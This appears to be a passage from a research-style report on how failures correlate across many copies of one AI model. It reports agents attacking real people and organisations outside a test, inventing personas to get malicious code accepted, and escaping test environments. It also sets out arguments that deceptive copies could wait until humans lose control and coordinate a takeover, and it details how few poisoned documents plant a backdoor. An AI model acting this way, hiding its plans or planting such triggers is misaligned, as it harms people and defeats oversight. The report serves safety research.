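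The 3.4% figure itself shouldn't be applied to AI. Copies of a model have exactly the same weights, whereas two pumps wear differently and may have been serviced by different mechanics. That suggests a higher β for AI, but copies also receive far more varied inputs than pumps do, which suggests the opposite.

A closer comparison would be redundant digital control systems, in which several computers run the same software to do the same job. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could support an estimate for such systems. The laboratory's study is unfinished.

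### What a clean test can show

A company usually tests its model's safety on many prompts. By the rule of three, if the model never fails in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, this bound is about 0.001, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 would get through 3,000 independent trials without failing only about 5% of the time.

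The rule applies only to inputs from the same population as the test prompts. Suppose the model fails whenever it reads one kind of false news story, and such stories make up one in a million of its usual inputs. A random test of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one. On the day such a story reaches every news feed, all 10,000 copies may read it, and a test with no failures is no evidence of what they will do.

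Even a test that draws its prompts from the right population can mislead if all the trials share a hidden state. A company might run all 3,000 prompts in one afternoon, with the same system prompt, the same date and the same version of every connected website. If the date matters, the company has tried one date, not 3,000. The chance that a model with an average failure rate of 0.001 passes such a test depends heavily on the correlation between trials:

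- With independent trials, it passes about 5% of the time.
- In the beta-binomial model with r = 0.01, it passes about 71% of the time.
- If all the trials fail or none does, it passes 99.9% of the time.

To get the rule's usual guarantee in the last case, the company would need 3,000 separate draws of the hidden state, which would take more than eight years at one a day.

More varied prompts would fix this, but more prompts of the same kind would not. If a cause makes half the copies fail, five trials under that cause have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. The company could therefore divide its 3,000 trials among 600 suspected triggers, five trials each, and be fairly sure of catching any that affect half the fleet. It would miss most triggers that affect only 1% of copies, although 100 failures at once might still be serious. It also can test only the triggers that someone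 has thought of, unless it generates some inputs by a method that doesn't rely on people to think of them.

A clean operating record has similar limits. If the company sees no mass failure in a year, or about 122 three-day correction windows, then by the rule of three a shared cause could still be present in up to about 2.5% of windows. A cause present in one window in a thousand would produce no mass failure in the first year 89% of the time.

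Some hidden states, such as a flaw in the weights, don't change from one window to the next. A flaw that any ordinary input can trigger would show up early, so a good record is evidence against it. The record is much weaker evidence against a flaw that only an unusual event can trigger, because windows without such an event don't test for it.

### Why one value of r is not enough

So far, r has been a single number for the whole fleet, but in the nuclear data it seems to vary with the cause of failure. For motor-driven pumps in groups of two, Ma and colleagues estimate that 1.07% of all failure events involve both pumps. The share was 1.52% for design errors, 1.94% for human error, and 3.47% for environmental causes such as heat or debris. The differences were much larger for some other kinds of equipment, with environmental shares up to 16 times the overall figure. Ma and colleagues caution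 that the estimates by cause are more uncertain because they combine dissimilar equipment.

The correlation between copies' failures probably depends on the cause. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a customer's date of birth, may be nearly independent, while a trigger that exposes a flaw in the weights might affect almost every copy that meets it. Averaging the two can make a dangerous fleet look harmless. Suppose each copy fails on its own with probability 0.0009 per window, and once in 10,000 windows a trigger makes 90% of copies fail. The long-run correlation r between two copies' failures is about 0.08, which seems weak. Failures in the other 9,999 windows are independent, so an operator who estimated r from a typical year, with no trigger, would get a figure close to zero.

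For each trigger, it is more useful to estimate what share of the copies will meet it within one correction window and what share of those will fail. If 3% of 10,000 copies use a website and a change to its layout makes 90% of those fail, 270 copies fail. If a false story reaches 80% of the copies and fools 5% of those, 400 fail. The operator can often estimate the first share from its own records. Estimating the second requires experiments that expose many copies to the same trigger. A company that hopes to lower the second share by mixing different models has to test whether those models fail on different inputs.

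Good estimates may be hard to get for rare, harmful actions, and they become harder to get as safety improves. US nuclear plants recorded about 33 shared-cause failures a year between 1997 and 2001 and about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the lack of failures to make their estimates increasingly difficult. They have more than two decades of records from an entire industry, whereas an AI company that replaces its model every few months has to redo much of its measurement each time, because the new weights may have different triggers.

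## Theory: whether deliberate failure would come all at once and without warning

The timing of the triggers in the previous section, such as a false news story, is unrelated to whether people can correct the copies. Some alignment researchers worry about a model whose trigger is the loss of people's ability to correct it. It would behave well while people could retrain it or shut it down, and stop behaving well once they no longer could. Clean tests and years of good records would be weak evidence against this possibility, because the trigger would not occur while people were in control.

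Such a failure would be deliberate only in the sense that the model's actions would steer towards an outcome its developers didn't intend, and behaving well in the meantime would help bring that outcome about. Researchers call a model like this "deceptive". The argument doesn't require the model to be conscious.

### The correlated automation failure

In 2019, two years before he defined low-stakes alignment, Christiano described how a society that relied on AI for most of its work could lose control abruptly. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he meant the scenario as a picture of what failure would look like if they didn't. Its steps, with what each assumes, are roughly these:

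1. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A model that seeks influence would also score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do good work. This assumes that training produces such models reasonably often. Christiano didn't know how often, but he found it very plausible that it would happen by default.
2. Testing fails to remove them. If developers favour systems that seem helpful and honest, then seeming helpful and honest becomes the best way to gain influence. This assumes that the models can outthink whoever, or whatever, is checking them.
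3. Now and then a system fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People repair the small failures, and if they do it well they may never see a medium-sized one. This assumes that the repairs leave the underlying problem in place.
4. Society hands over so much work that it could not recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from doing their jobs. This assumes that people keep no way of managing without the systems, which he thought might be very expensive to do.
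5. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failures change the conditions that other systems work in, so those systems face inputs unlike their training data and fail too, while frightened people make things worse. This assumes that the disturbance spreads faster than anyone can contain it.

The breakdown would be partly accidental and partly deliberate. Automated systems could fail one after another under unfamiliar conditions without any of them seeking influence, and people would normally repair them afterwards. Christiano argues that people couldn't do so in this case because some of the systems still running would be seeking influence and too sophisticated to remove. If he is wrong that training produces such systems, the cascade could still happen, but it probably wouldn't be permanent.

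The alignment researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether influence-seeking systems would gain from a breakdown, since the most influential ones would have the most to lose. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. Society might never recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders have some strong way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Dai thought that today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup would get them nothing better than what they have.

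Ngo replied that much depends on how powerful each system is. If the systems were about as powerful as companies are now, a group of them would struggle to cause a catastrophe if the others opposed them. If they were as powerful as countries, it would be fairly easy.

Another commenter later became less confident in the scenario because it was so vague. Christiano hadn't specified whether the systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Without those details it is hard to tell a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one, and the scenario depends on that difference.

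### Hubinger's argument from similar systems

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave a more specific reason in 2020 to expect failures to coincide. He thought most advanced AI systems in use at any one time would be copies or close relatives of each other. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer would run many copies of the model it already had. Most organisations would pay to use an existing model instead of training their own, and rivals who did train one would imitate whatever method had already worked. Developers would also use each model to help build the next.

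Hubinger concluded that the systems in use would probably be all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. If they were deceptive, they could wait until an attempt to seize control was likely to succeed and then all act together. No small failure would come first, so developers would have to get the first advanced system right before deploying it. Christiano's low-stakes argument would not help, because it relies on the developer training on each failure as it occurs.

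This conclusion combines the claims that copies share dispositions, that they can coordinate, and that their first joint failure would be unrecoverable. Each could be true without the others. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pressed Hubinger on the reasoning in a long online exchange, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo joined.

### Whether copies share dispositions

This is true almost by definition for exact copies, because their weights are identical. Their instructions can still be quite different, as when a developer tells one copy to write code and another to look for sabotage in it.

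The claim is much less certain for closely related models that are not exact copies. Shah expected future systems to use similar algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. He thought alignment depended heavily on that training. He still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would work to make them so.

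Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do all the jobs, because it then mostly directs the model to the right job and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. When Shah asked how such a model would have to differ from the models of 2020, Hubinger said roughly that it would need to be pursuing a fairly coherent goal of its own, and that he was quite uncertain about this.

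Some indirect evidence supports Hubinger. Researchers have found that beyond a certain size, larger neural networks differ less in their predictions when trained on different samples of data. But these results come from simplified mathematical models and relatively small experiments, and similar predictions on familiar kinds of data don't imply similar goals.

Shared dispositions also make inspection easier. A developer who finds a dangerous tendency in one copy has found it in all of them, and can test one copy in thousands of situations before running the rest. A tendency that appears only when people have lost control is harder to find. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), pointed out that developers can't safely put a model in a situation where civilisation really is vulnerable to it. They can only simulate one, and a capable model might recognise the simulation.

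### Whether copies can coordinate

Shah thought Hubinger's argument for easy coordination would also apply to humans, who are built very much alike but still fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can be in conflict if each one's goal refers to itself, as when identical twins both want the last seat on a train. Hubinger agreed that AI systems might have goals of this kind, but he expected the systems to be much more alike than humans are, and to cooperate fairly well even when their goals conflicted.

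Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes the ability of AI agents to coordinate from their ability to do harm together. A group of agents might be powerful enough to disempower humanity if they all acted at once, but have no private way to coordinate. In that case, people could reduce the danger by limiting and monitoring communication between agents. Carlsmith thought this might be an important defence against systems somewhat more capable than humans, but doubted it would hold against much more capable ones.

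Limiting communication between agents doesn't help if many of them try to seize power within a few days of each other for separate reasons. Carlsmith considered it very unlikely that they would all pick the same moment by chance. But a war or a natural disaster could make an attempt more promising for all of them at once, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt the others to try.

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) compares the situation to a revolt. As an invented example, suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at −9, and continuing to work normally at 0. It then gains by joining an attempt only if the chance of success is above 90%. If success depends on how many others join, there are two stable outcomes. Either all the systems behave because each expects the others to, or all of them rebel because each expects the others to.

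Anything that weakens human control raises every system's chance of rebelling successfully, and each system that joins raises it further. Christiano expected the peaceful outcome to become less stable as overpowering people became easier, because fewer rebels would then be enough to change what the rest expected.

Copies of one model might be able to predict one another's decisions without communicating, since each could use its own reasoning as a guide. But a copy would have to know which other systems were copies and what information they had. It would also have to be right that the copies assigned to monitor it would reach the same conclusion despite their different instructions.

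### Whether the first joint failure would be unrecoverable

Whether a joint failure is unrecoverable in Christiano's sense depends more on the world around the copies than on the copies, because it is unrecoverable only if people lose the means of correction. In the earlier bank example, the developer can still roll the model back, even if the bank can't be saved.

In February 2023, Christiano guessed that if every deep learning system turned against people at the same time, people would probably be fine, though he didn't consider it totally obvious. The guess concerned systems much less capable than today's. He also expected that AI systems would at some point be able to take over together, even if things went well. In the good futures he imagined, people held off on reaching that point until they were confident that the systems wouldn't try.

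The speed of a joint failure matters as well as its size. Carlsmith imagined one agent escaping from its developer and copying itself across data centres in one country, and a second agent later doing the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may regain full control after the first before the second happens, but if the escapes are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once.

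People can also delay the point at which recovery becomes impossible. Carlsmith argued that if only other powerful agents can restrain the most powerful one, all of them together may be able to take over. He therefore suggested relying more on humans and on software that doesn't pursue goals, including tools whose properties people can verify.

### Whether there would be a warning

Shah thought that Hubinger's prediction of no warning required AI systems to jump suddenly from being barely able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. In Shah's view, the usual reasons to expect AI abilities to improve gradually apply to a group of systems as much as to a single one.

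Hubinger replied that his argument didn't need a jump. A deceptive system might act too early if it feared that a rival with different goals would act first, or that its developer would replace it. If the other systems and its successor share its goals, it has little reason to hurry.

Kokotajlo defended the same conclusion by distinguishing three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve smoothly, but if deception and judgement became reliable first, no system would attempt a takeover until it was likely to succeed. He compared this to a mutiny, where the captain may see no failed attempts beforehand because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough.

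Shah accepted that a takeover might succeed without an earlier failed one, but he expected plenty of other warnings. People deceive each other for small gains all the time, without first waiting until they can take over the world. He listed several ways that a misaligned system could give itself away:

- It might be too incompetent to hide what it was doing.
- It might try something deceptive and get caught.
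- It might gamble on a bad plan because its developer was about to replace it.
- A researcher might demonstrate the problem convincingly.
- Another AI system might expose it.

Similarity between systems makes it less likely that one AI will expose another, but Shah didn't think it had much effect on the other possible sources of warning. Hubinger disagreed about two of them. He thought a coordinated attempt would be harder to bungle, and that a system would have less reason to fear being replaced by a similar one.

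At Kokotajlo's request, Shah estimated the chance of at least one warning at each of several levels of severity. He assumed that abilities would improve without sudden jumps and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do that much damage.

| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly to trust | An assistant falsely claims that it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
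| Comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI secretly plans and blows up an enemy's building | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that much of the argument was about what counted as a warning. Shah included anything that would persuade experts, including behaviour that a developer caught in training. Hubinger included only obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, and expected none by default from a deceptive one. Kokotajlo cared most about how people would react, and doubted that the milder warnings would make companies much more cautious.

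Hubinger's prediction is less likely to hold when there are many copies. Suppose 10,000 deceptive copies are all waiting for a good opportunity, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mistakenly acting too early in any three-day correction window. If their mistakes are independent, about 12 copies will act early in a year, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 200,000. For an even chance of a year with no early action, each copy's chance of a mistake would have to be about 1 in 1.8 million per window.

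Even if people noticed only one in ten early attempts, they would have about a 70% chance of noticing at least one in the year. The first systems to act would also tend to be those that most overestimated their chances, so their attempts would be more likely than average to fail.

But copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time. If either all 10,000 act early or none do, with the same 1 in 100,000 chance per window, there is a 99.9% chance that none will do so in a year. Hubinger's argument therefore depends on the copies sharing judgement about timing as well as goals. Differences in their inputs, or randomness in how they choose each word, could make a few act early.

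Cotra added a reason why even a clear warning might not help. She imagined a company that runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of one model and takes only the obvious precautions. When the company catches the model doing something alarming, it gives that behaviour a very low score in training. The model may learn not to seize power, or it may learn not to try when people are likely to catch it. Either lesson would produce the same good behaviour while people are in control, so retraining could stop the small failures without preventing a large one.

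Christiano described the same risk in 2023. If developers train only against the bad behaviour they manage to correct, a model might learn that bad behaviour works only on a larger scale. He wasn't sure which lesson a model would learn from training, and Cotra wasn't sure her narrower argument was right. Her scenario deliberately leaves out better precautions, such as training methods that don't reward a model for misleading its evaluators.

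### How expectations about warnings have changed

Christiano seems to have become somewhat more confident that there would be evidence in advance. In 2019 he thought people might get no medium-sized warnings. By 2023 he considered it very likely that AI systems would do some "crazy" things before any catastrophe, and thought that if the problem was real, there was a very good chance of fairly compelling laboratory demonstrations. He would still have been surprised to see AI systems take over a country beforehand. His main concern was that people would carry on regardless, because it takes some imagination to see how incidents like a damaged server could lead to the loss of civilisation. He put the chance of the outcomes in his talk at tens of percent.

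A more recent post, *Preparing for a warning shot*, gives three reasons to think the assumption that there would be no meaningful warning is weaker than it used to look: developers keep changing models' weights, models' abilities are uneven, and progress may be slow or may fizzle out. Uneven abilities are a particular problem for Kokotajlo's argument, because a model could become good at breaking into computers well before it was any good at judging whether it would be caught. Frequent changes to the weights give a deceptive model a reason to act soon, unless its successor would have the same goals.

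After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes more than a thousand agents coordinating to escape their testing environment, undetected. One of the outside investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get".

The incident is evidence against the idea that misbehaving copies will always stay hidden until they can win. It is much weaker evidence about whether some other model is waiting, since a waiting model would not have taken part. In response, OpenAI said it would isolate its test environments more strictly, restrict internet access and spend more on monitoring the reasoning its models write out as they work. These measures limit what the copies can do or shorten the correction window. They don't teach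 a model to hide its plans unless the company also penalises the model in training for what the monitors find.

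## Experiments: copies of one model under the same trigger

When experiments expose many copies of a model to the same trigger, the measured share that fails ranges from nearly 100%, for triggers that researchers planted, to a few percent, for misbehaviour that nobody planted. Copies seem to fail together most reliably when one short input determines the outcome, and they diverge more when the outcome depends on a long series of their own earlier choices.

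### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone puts into a model through its training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then does what the tampered examples taught it. Attackers could plant backdoors, but researchers also use them as a stand-in for flaws that a developer doesn't know about. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can count the failures.

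*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small open model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. From training examples that start with a short phrase, the model learns to agree with the user instead. Afterwards it still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it would have without the tampering. When the phrase is present, it follows the wrong suggestion almost every time. Nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. The paper proposes looking for traces of the phrase in the weights.

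The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor works. This isn't quite the same as the share of copies that fail. A rate of 50% could mean that half the prompts always produce the bad answer and the other half never do, so 10,000 copies given the same prompt would either all fail or all succeed. It could also mean that every prompt produces the bad answer half the time, so about 5,000 of the copies would fail. The distinction disappears near 100%, because almost any copy then fails on almost any prompt.

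Planting a backdoor takes little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how improbable the text is. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the actual rise was above 200. The attack worked even though the models picked each word partly at random, as deployed models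 usually do.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training, to switch from English to German after a trigger. It switched almost every time, while similar phrases had no effect. They also gave two chat models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a trigger that made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. How well this worked on Llama depended on the number of tampered examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

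Because these triggers are precise, a tester who tries a nearly correct phrase sees normal behavior and gets no hint of being close. The precision also limits the damage somewhat, since copies that meet a paraphrase of the trigger would mostly keep working.

These experiments do not show whether a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. When the researchers continued to train the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test the effect of post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant through steps such as training on example conversations and rewarding preferred answers.

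*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models trained to work as agents on a command line. It compared three model sizes, two triggers and two ways of writing the tampered documents. One way of writing them produced a backdoor that survived all of the post-training for both triggers, in the models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The other produced a much weaker backdoor. The backdoor worked better in larger models, perhaps because they are better at retaining a rare association. The poisoned models did about as well as a clean one on ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

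The tampered documents made up 0.1% of the training data in that experiment, roughly 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model. Even together, the two results don't show that 250 documents would produce a backdoor that survives post-training in a commercial model.

Experiments with planted triggers show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still fail in nearly every copy that receives one particular input. They don't measure how often training creates such a trigger by accident. An accidental trigger might well be less reliable, because nobody has chosen training examples to make the model respond to it consistently.

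### Why dates and news events matter most

A backdoor triggered by a phrase can affect only the copies that come across the phrase. Suppose 30,000 copies each make 45 decisions an hour, about the rate on Anthropic's internal platform, and one input in a million contains the phrase. About 97 copies would then misbehave over three days, at scattered times. The first would probably misbehave within an hour or two, and if the company noticed, it could shut the copies down before most of the others failed.

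If the trigger is a date instead, every copy that knows the date encounters it at the same time. Each copy acts about every 80 seconds, so nearly all 30,000 would misbehave within a minute and a half of midnight. The trigger would cause no failures before then to warn the company.

The timing depends on where the copies get the date. If the platform puts the same server time into every system prompt, the date changes in the same second for all of them. If each copy uses its customer's local time, the change is spread over about a day, and failures in the first time zones would give people in the others some warning.

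The experiments described above used triggers that researchers could insert into a prompt. A date in a system prompt is also text, so a model could presumably learn to respond to it in the same way. Responding to a date that isn't in the prompt would be harder, because the model would have to infer the date from other clues.

A news event spreads less evenly, over hours, to the copies that search the web, read email or hear about it from their users. The reports come in thousands of different wordings. The tests with similar phrases suggest that most reports would not trigger a model that has learned a particular phrase. If the model has learned to recognise the event itself, nearly all of them would trigger it.

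A company can test whether a date triggers failure by changing the date in the system prompt and running the model as usual. If a date makes nearly every copy fail, one trial per date is enough to find it, so checking each day of the next five years would take about 1,800 trials. The model might still work out the real date from a web page or a file, so the company would have to change those too. News events are much harder to test because nobody can list them in advance and a model may recognise an invented one.

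### When identical copies behave differently

Some flaws affect only part of a model's behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, though it may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training a model to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Later researchers produced the effect in three families of open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

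Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's misalignment after narrow training varied from question to question. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the training, which suggests that some of the model's weak spots were already there.

If so, copies that receive the same question are more likely to fail together than copies that receive different ones. A company whose copies all do the same job could see nearly all of them fail, or none. A company that uses the same model for more varied work would see a moderate number of failures in any week.

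AISI's tests in July 2026 show more realistically how much copies can differ. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took actions outside the test against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

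Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run out of 35, and the other five models had none in a combined 44 runs.

Anthropic also restarted several models from the same point in the attacking agent's transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

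| Model | Starting point | Share that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with a planted phrase | Prompt containing the phrase | Nearly 100% |
| Mythos 5 | One point in the attacking agent's transcript | 83% |
| Mythos 5 | Beginning of the task | 21% (9 of 43) |
| Three other models | Same point in the transcript | 0–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Beginning of the task | 3% (1 of 35) |
| Five other models | Beginning of the task | 0% (0 of 44) |

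The replays counted only the attack on the software project, while the full runs counted any unsanctioned action, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The samples are also small. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%.

Copies of a model usually pick each word partly at random, so two copies with the same weights and the same prompt soon write different sentences. Each copy's earlier text becomes part of its input, so the differences grow. As an invented example, suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of taking a first unsanctioned step at each of 47 points in a long task. About 21% of copies will take one, and rarely at the same moment. A modest tendency can therefore produce a result like AISI's.

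An operator can remove this randomness by having the software always choose the most likely word. The model's behaviour is then easier to reproduce in a test, but copies with identical inputs will nearly always succeed or fail together.

The replays held the context fixed, so the copies could differ only through randomness, and 83% of them misbehaved in the same way. Most of the Mythos 5 runs never got that far. AISI traced most of the unsanctioned actions to one agent's sustained activity, which suggests that few copies reached that agent's position and that most copies in that position would have acted as it did.

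This matters for companies that start many copies from one agent's notes. If 1,000 copies begin with a summary of the same bad situation, they resemble the replays more than the original runs. AISI's follow-up experiments similarly gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

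A different context can also reverse a copy's judgement. In an earlier incident, a misconfiguration connected Mythos 5 to the real internet while its instructions described a simulation. The copy in that session recognised the outputs as real in 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies each piece of output from the session without the rest of the context, and they judged the outputs to come from real systems 79% of the time, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

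A separate copy without the context might therefore be a useful check on a working one, despite having the same weights. But a copy's answers in an interview are a poor guide to what it will do at work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Even if 10,000 copies all gave reassuring opinions of a plan, their answers might not show what they would do.

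These results give a rough estimate of the pairwise correlation, r. In the simple model from earlier, in which a common cause is either present or absent, r is about equal to the share of copies that fail when the cause is present. If a hard task like AISI's were the common cause, r would be about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Divergence between copies makes a total failure much less likely, but 0.2 is still a large correlation. If 10,000 copies of Mythos 5 all met the same conditions, about 2,100 would misbehave. In the earlier bank example, 2,000 were enough to exhaust the bank's cash.

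Differences in the copies' work would reduce the number further. If only a tenth of the fleet had a task of this kind, the expected number would fall to about 210.

AISI's 122 runs were not independent trials, because some shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the test. AISI noted, however, that some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert on July 28. Noticing the problem took up to three days, which was almost all of the time it took to correct it.

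The same clustering appears on a far larger scale in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. It found four, or one in about 120 million. All four came from cyber security evaluations built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. The average rate across all transcripts therefore gives almost no information about how models behave under that misconfiguration.

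### Forecasting failures in a larger deployment

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small test how often a rare failure will appear in a large deployment.

Their method first estimates the probability that the model gives a particular bad response to each test query. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that response. Researchers can estimate the probability by asking the same query many times. For a specific wording of the response, they can also calculate it directly from the model, which takes far less computation.

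Most of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probability, p, of triggering a failure. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, predicts how such maximums grow with sample size. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores from the test. They plot these against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

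For an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the bad response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. A straight line implies that it halves again with each tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
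| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing any bad responses would be about 1 in 9,000. With a million queries, the same curve predicts about five bad responses.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts to test whether the model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions.

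They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table gives the typical error size, converted from the averages they report.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest harmful query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries that often produce the harmful response | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
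| Chance of at least one harmful response | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

Most forecasts were within tenfold of the actual value, but the average error was 50-fold, so some misses were enormous. More encouragingly, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they lead developers to release models too confidently.

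The largest deployment they simulated had 500,000 queries. They argue that extrapolating from there to billions of queries is only a slightly bigger step, because the line on the graph is already straight. This may be right, but they couldn't check it, and in a related experiment their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

An unseen trigger defeats the method for a more basic reason, which is that the forecast assumes the deployment's queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. The model that switched to German after its trigger behaved normally on ordinary prompts, and even on prompts with a similar phrase. The ten highest scores in a test without the trigger would therefore carry no information about what the trigger does. The line through them could predict a tiny risk for a billion queries,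 and that prediction might be accurate until a query contained the trigger.

A date is the hardest case because it changes every query at once. Developers can collect realistic queries in a small public trial, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this does not account for changes over time.

They suggest monitoring a live system with the method, by tracking the highest probability observed and forecasting how much longer the deployment can safely continue. This could work well when users' requests change gradually. But if a trigger makes nearly all copies fail on their next decision, the probability would jump at the same time as the harm occurs.

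Their forecasts also cover rare failures and the chance that at least one occurs, but not how many copies fail together. For a million-query deployment with five expected failures, the forecast would be the same whether five copies failed separately over a month or all five failed within a minute because their queries came from the same breaking news.

### Failures that pass from copy to copy

The failures described so far could happen without the copies communicating. Researchers have also studied cascades, in which copies pass a fault to one another through messages.

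*Agent Smith* (2024), an early study of this, simulated agents that could handle images as well as text. Its main result was that one image could jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". Jailbreaking a model means getting around the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

In exponential spread, each round of messages multiplies the number of affected copies. Suppose the number doubles every round at first, then grows more slowly as fewer unaffected copies remain. A fault that starts in one copy out of a million would reach about 1% of them after 13 rounds, half after 20 and 99% after 27. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, it would reach half after 10 rounds. Making the fleet 1,000 times larger only doubles the time to reach half, so size gives a fleet little protection.

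The warning time depends on the length of a round. An alarm that sounds when 1% of copies are affected leaves about seven rounds before half of them are. That is about nine minutes if copies exchange messages every 80 seconds, or about seven hours if they exchange messages once an hour.

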